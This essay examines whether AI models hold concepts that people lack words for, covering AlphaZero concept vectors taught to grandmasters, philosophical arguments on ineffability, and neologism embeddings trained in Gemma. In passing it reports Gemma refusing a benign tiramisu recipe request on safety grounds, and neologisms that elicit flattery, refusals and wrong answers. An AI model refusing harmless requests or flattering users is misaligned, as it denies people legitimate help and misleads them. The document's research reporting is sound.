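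They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move. For each position, the search gave a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same point in a rejected one. The researchers then looked for a vector $v$ that solves

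$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t.$$

The vector stands for something that is more strongly present throughout the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, makes most of them zero. (As printed, $v = 0$ satisfies every condition, so the actual computation must exclude it somehow.)

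An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a check on concepts that people had already labelled. For a set of strategic themes, the conditions held in about 92 percent of new cases. Moving the activations along these vectors could also improve AlphaZero's results on puzzles with the same theme, so the network seems to use at least some of the vectors.

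Most of the candidate vectors did not pass the next two steps:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an early stage of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions typical of the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Useful concepts had to help more than training on random positions did. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
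- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and computed the main directions of each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector better than an equal number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent of those left.

At the layer used most, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. But the novelty test compares positions rather than ideas, so a concept could pass because grandmasters rarely reach such positions, even if they would know exactly how to play them. The test also favours AlphaZero's games, because the concept vectors came from positions in those games.

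### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

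| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less than three standard errors above zero. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported error implies.

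It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted them to look for strange moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely because players at this level look for such moves anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have helped test this, but only the student networks had a control of this kind.

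### New concepts or new combinations?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking a black pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position. In one continuation, White can then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn's advance.

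Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, and queen sacrifices are rare but famous. Schut and colleagues say that players know the elements of this concept from other contexts, but that the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmaster. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero pushes a pawn away from its own king to open the position. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, so the vector may represent several ideas.

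New combinations of old concepts seem to describe these results best. They also fit the researchers' definition of superhuman knowledge, which includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. They are enough to support the claim that machines form different concepts, because many ordinary words name combinations too. In chess, for example, a "fork" is one piece attacking two others at once.

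AlphaZero is a favourable case for finding concepts that people have no word for, though, because it never saw a human game. Language models learn mostly from what people write, so their concepts are probably closer to ours.

### Three ways to lack a word

"There is no word for it" can mean at least three things:

1. No single word exists, but a phrase will do. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a feeling of warmth and cosiness in company.
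2. No usable description exists. People could describe the concept in principle, but only at great length or too vaguely to be of any help.
3. No description is possible, however long.

Speakers can easily supply a word their language lacks. The linguist Roman Jakobson gave the example of Chukchee, a Siberian language in which "chalk" became "writing soap". *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* treats missing words as facts about vocabulary, because speakers can coin them at any time and define them using words they already have.

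The AlphaZero concepts may be examples of the second kind. Schut and colleagues describe one of them as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which is hardly enough for a player to know where to move. They say their explanations may not capture the full depth of the concepts. But a chess writer with more time might describe them better.

Philosophers have long asked whether anything is of the third kind. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether some truths are beyond what people can think or say, even in principle.

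### Katz: every proposition has a sentence

The philosopher Jerrold Katz's principle of effability (1978) states that every natural language has a sentence for each proposition. The principle sets no limit on the sentence's length, so it allows for a concept whose shortest description fills a book.

Katz claims that every language can express every proposition. If so, any sentence in one language has a translation in every other, and a single untranslatable sentence would refute him. According to *Philosophy and Translatability*, linguists have proposed several counterexamples, which have severe consequences for Katz's exact formulation of the principle of translatability. But the data are often hard to interpret, and a slightly weaker principle may still hold.

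Any fact about what a vector does in a model is a proposition, although the vector itself is not, since it isn't true or false. If Katz is right, some sentence states that fact, but people may never find that sentence.

### Quine: too many translations

W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of translation is a different problem, in which two translation manuals could fit everything that the speakers of a language say and do, yet disagree with each other. In his example from *Word and Object* (1960), speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing doesn't settle which, because anyone who points at one also points at the other.

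Too many descriptions fit a model's behaviour, and a description is less useful if nothing can show that it is the right one. This hardly matters for predicting what the model will do, since two descriptions that fit all of its behaviour make the same predictions. It matters more for claims about what the model believes.

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, quotes Quine's related remark that when we translate, "we are bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own." If so, an English description of AlphaZero's ideas will sound like familiar chess even if the ideas are new. Schut and colleagues make much the same point to explain why they measured novelty with vectors instead of judging it from descriptions.

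### Davidson: no wholly alien concepts

Davidson argues that nobody can make sense of a language, or a system of concepts, that is completely untranslatable:

1. To recognise such a system as a rival to our own, we would have to say that its sentences are largely true but that we can't translate them.
2. We understand truth in another language only through translation. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that statement translates the sentence.
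3. So we don't understand what "largely true but untranslatable" would mean.

Davidson's argument bears on the claim that no description is possible, but only when translation fails completely. He accepts that one language may have a predicate with no match in another. We can recognise such a gap because we can translate most of what surrounds it. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a single indescribable concept in AlphaZero, which shares the board, the pieces and the rules with human players.

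It is also doubtful that the argument applies to activations, because AlphaZero doesn't assert anything and researchers can study a vector's effects without treating it as speech. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* argues that we can compare the content of scientific theories even when we can't translate one into another. In chess, we can compare two plans by playing them out.

None of these arguments is a reason to think that models have concepts that can't be described. Hewitt and colleagues grant that it may be possible to describe any concept, and their argument requires only that the description be too cumbersome.

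### Do people need concise names?

The case for concise names is mostly practical. Hewitt and colleagues point out that without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. The word also lets people form others, such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". Successful words also have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific to be of much use, while "thing" applies to too much to be informative.

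They also hope that new names will reduce wishful thinking. When OpenAI researchers called part of a network a "sentiment neuron" in 2017, the label implied that the network's concept of sentiment was the same as ours. A new name would have left that question open.

The grandmasters are a counterexample to the strongest form of the claim, since they apparently learned something from AlphaZero through examples, without any names. Names would still have helped them discuss the concepts. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a name isn't sufficient for understanding either. A neologism explains nothing until someone learns what it stands for.

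### Training a new word

A neologism for a language model is a new token with its own embedding. Training it takes four steps:

1. Add a token $w$ to the model's vocabulary, and start its embedding $E_w$ at random or from that of an existing word.
2. Write prompts $x$ that contain the new word, such as "Give me a $w$ answer".
3. For each prompt, collect a chosen response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a rejected response $y_r$ that doesn't.
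4. Adjust $E_w$, and nothing else, to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that measures this preference, training looks for

$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big].$$

The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the new word. A neologism is like a soft prompt, except that users can put it anywhere in a sentence.

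Hewitt and colleagues trained three such words for Google's Gemma model. Two of them taught it human concepts. The first of these replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The original model never met these limits on the test questions, but many answers did with the new word.

The second word was for diversity. They gave a stronger model up to four earlier answers to a question, asked it for a different answer, and used the results as training examples. They then tested the word by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 attempts 69 percent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so it found the number within 100 attempts only about 20 percent of the time. With the word, it was much more likely to find the number.

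The third word, "good", stood for a concept of Gemma's own. The researchers had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Gemma gave a recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, but refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was "extremely not good", although the training had included no negations. Refusals were often among the answers that Gemma scored lowest.

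The effect on the scores was small. Gemma gave the "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2. The researchers also had to know where to look for the concept, because they defined it by Gemma's own scores. Finding a concept that nobody suspects would require another method, such as the search used on AlphaZero.

### Asking the model what a word means

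In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that models can describe words they have learned in this way. They trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B, each on 2,100 examples. They then asked the model for synonyms and gave it a twelve-question survey about what each word meant. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the survey answers into a single instruction.

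To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect remained. In the table, 0 percent is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100 percent is that of the training examples:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
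| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, even though the model had only been given examples of the behaviour and had never been trained to describe it.

A high score doesn't make a description accurate, however. The training examples for wrong answers were produced by asking for factually wrong or fatally flawed responses. The description was an instruction to give random words or strings of characters, avoid complete sentences and make spelling mistakes. It scored 127 percent because such answers are even more wrong, though in a different way.

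Some descriptions may also come more from Gemini than from Gemma. The researchers suspect that for the word about "like", Gemini based its instruction on how often "like" appeared in the survey answers. The same could have happened with the other words, since an answer full of flattery reveals the concept even without defining it.

### Synonyms that only machines share

In an informal earlier experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word that had been trained to produce one-sentence answers. Gemma's response included "lack" and a made-up explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been exposed to the new word.

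Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. The result with Gemini suggests the effect comes from the ordinary word "lack". The synonym may also be less alien than it seems, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing.

Many of the later synonyms seem to come from the embedding used to start training. The neologisms for long, short and one-sentence answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and the other four with that of "single". For short answers, Gemma's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For frequent use of "like", they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These describe the starting word rather than the concept. Similarly, the nearest word to a trained soft prompt can still be the token it started from.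 "Unrivaled" produced some flattery, but it could have come from "single" without any training. Testing synonyms of the starting word on an untrained model would show how much of the effect is due to the neologism.

### Combining the new words

To work like words, neologisms must also work in new sentences. Neologisms trained with just one phrasing scored 101 percent on average in that phrasing, but 52 percent when a prompt combined two neologisms. With more varied phrasings in training, the combinations scored 76 percent.

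The researchers also trained three words together, for answers that are short, contain numbers, or are "likely", meaning that a Gemini model assigns them a higher probability than a reference answer. They compared this with putting five examples in the prompt:

| Request | New words | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.74 | **0.92** |
| Numerical | 0.97 | **0.98** |
| Likely | **0.67** | 0.28 |
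| Short and numerical | 0.55 | **0.57** |
| Short and likely | 0.697 | **0.699** |
| Numerical and likely | **0.37** | 0.20 |
| All three | **0.48** | 0.39 |

The scores are success rates, combined by a harmonic mean for requests with more than one concept. The new words were clearly better only for requests that included "likely". This fits the argument for neologisms, because "likely" is the only one of the three that names a machine's concept, and people already have good ways to ask for short answers.

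Across both papers, only "good" and "likely" name a machine's concept. The other words name things the researchers could describe in advance, including five topics from a benchmark, such as islands and payments. The models could read the new words but not write them. So far, these experiments have mostly taught human concepts to machines, and have done much less to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts through new words.

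### Will larger models make new words unnecessary?

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow. They think models will probably remain vulnerable to meaningless changes in a prompt, which people can't reason about. They also expect superhuman models to widen the gap, because they will do things that people don't know how to do.

The second reply assumes that superhuman ability requires new concepts, but Schut and colleagues note that it can come from computing power alone. Early chess programs relied on human knowledge and won by examining far more positions than a person could.

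Still, the evidence for convergence is too mixed to show that scale will solve the problem. Scale seems to help with teaching human concepts to models. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues defined five of their words by ten examples in the prompt, Gemma reached 46 percent of the target effect on average, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96 percent. A strong model can thus learn many new words without training embeddings. But this doesn't help people learn a concept that the model has and they lack.

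### Are existing words enough?

The other objection is that a longer description can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are inconvenient and hard to combine. That is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't justify the claim in their paper's title that people can't understand AI with the words they have.

Their later results favour existing words, at least for human concepts. The long descriptions in ordinary English achieved 83 percent of the target effect on average, compared with 92 percent for the new words. On the five benchmark topics, the new words averaged 1.79 out of 2, while prompts that simply stated the topic averaged 1.82.

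These tests were easy for English because the researchers had used English instructions to create the training examples. "Likely" would be a harder test because its examples came from repeated sampling, with no instruction defining them. If the best English description of "likely" had much less effect than the new word, that would be some evidence that existing words are not enough.
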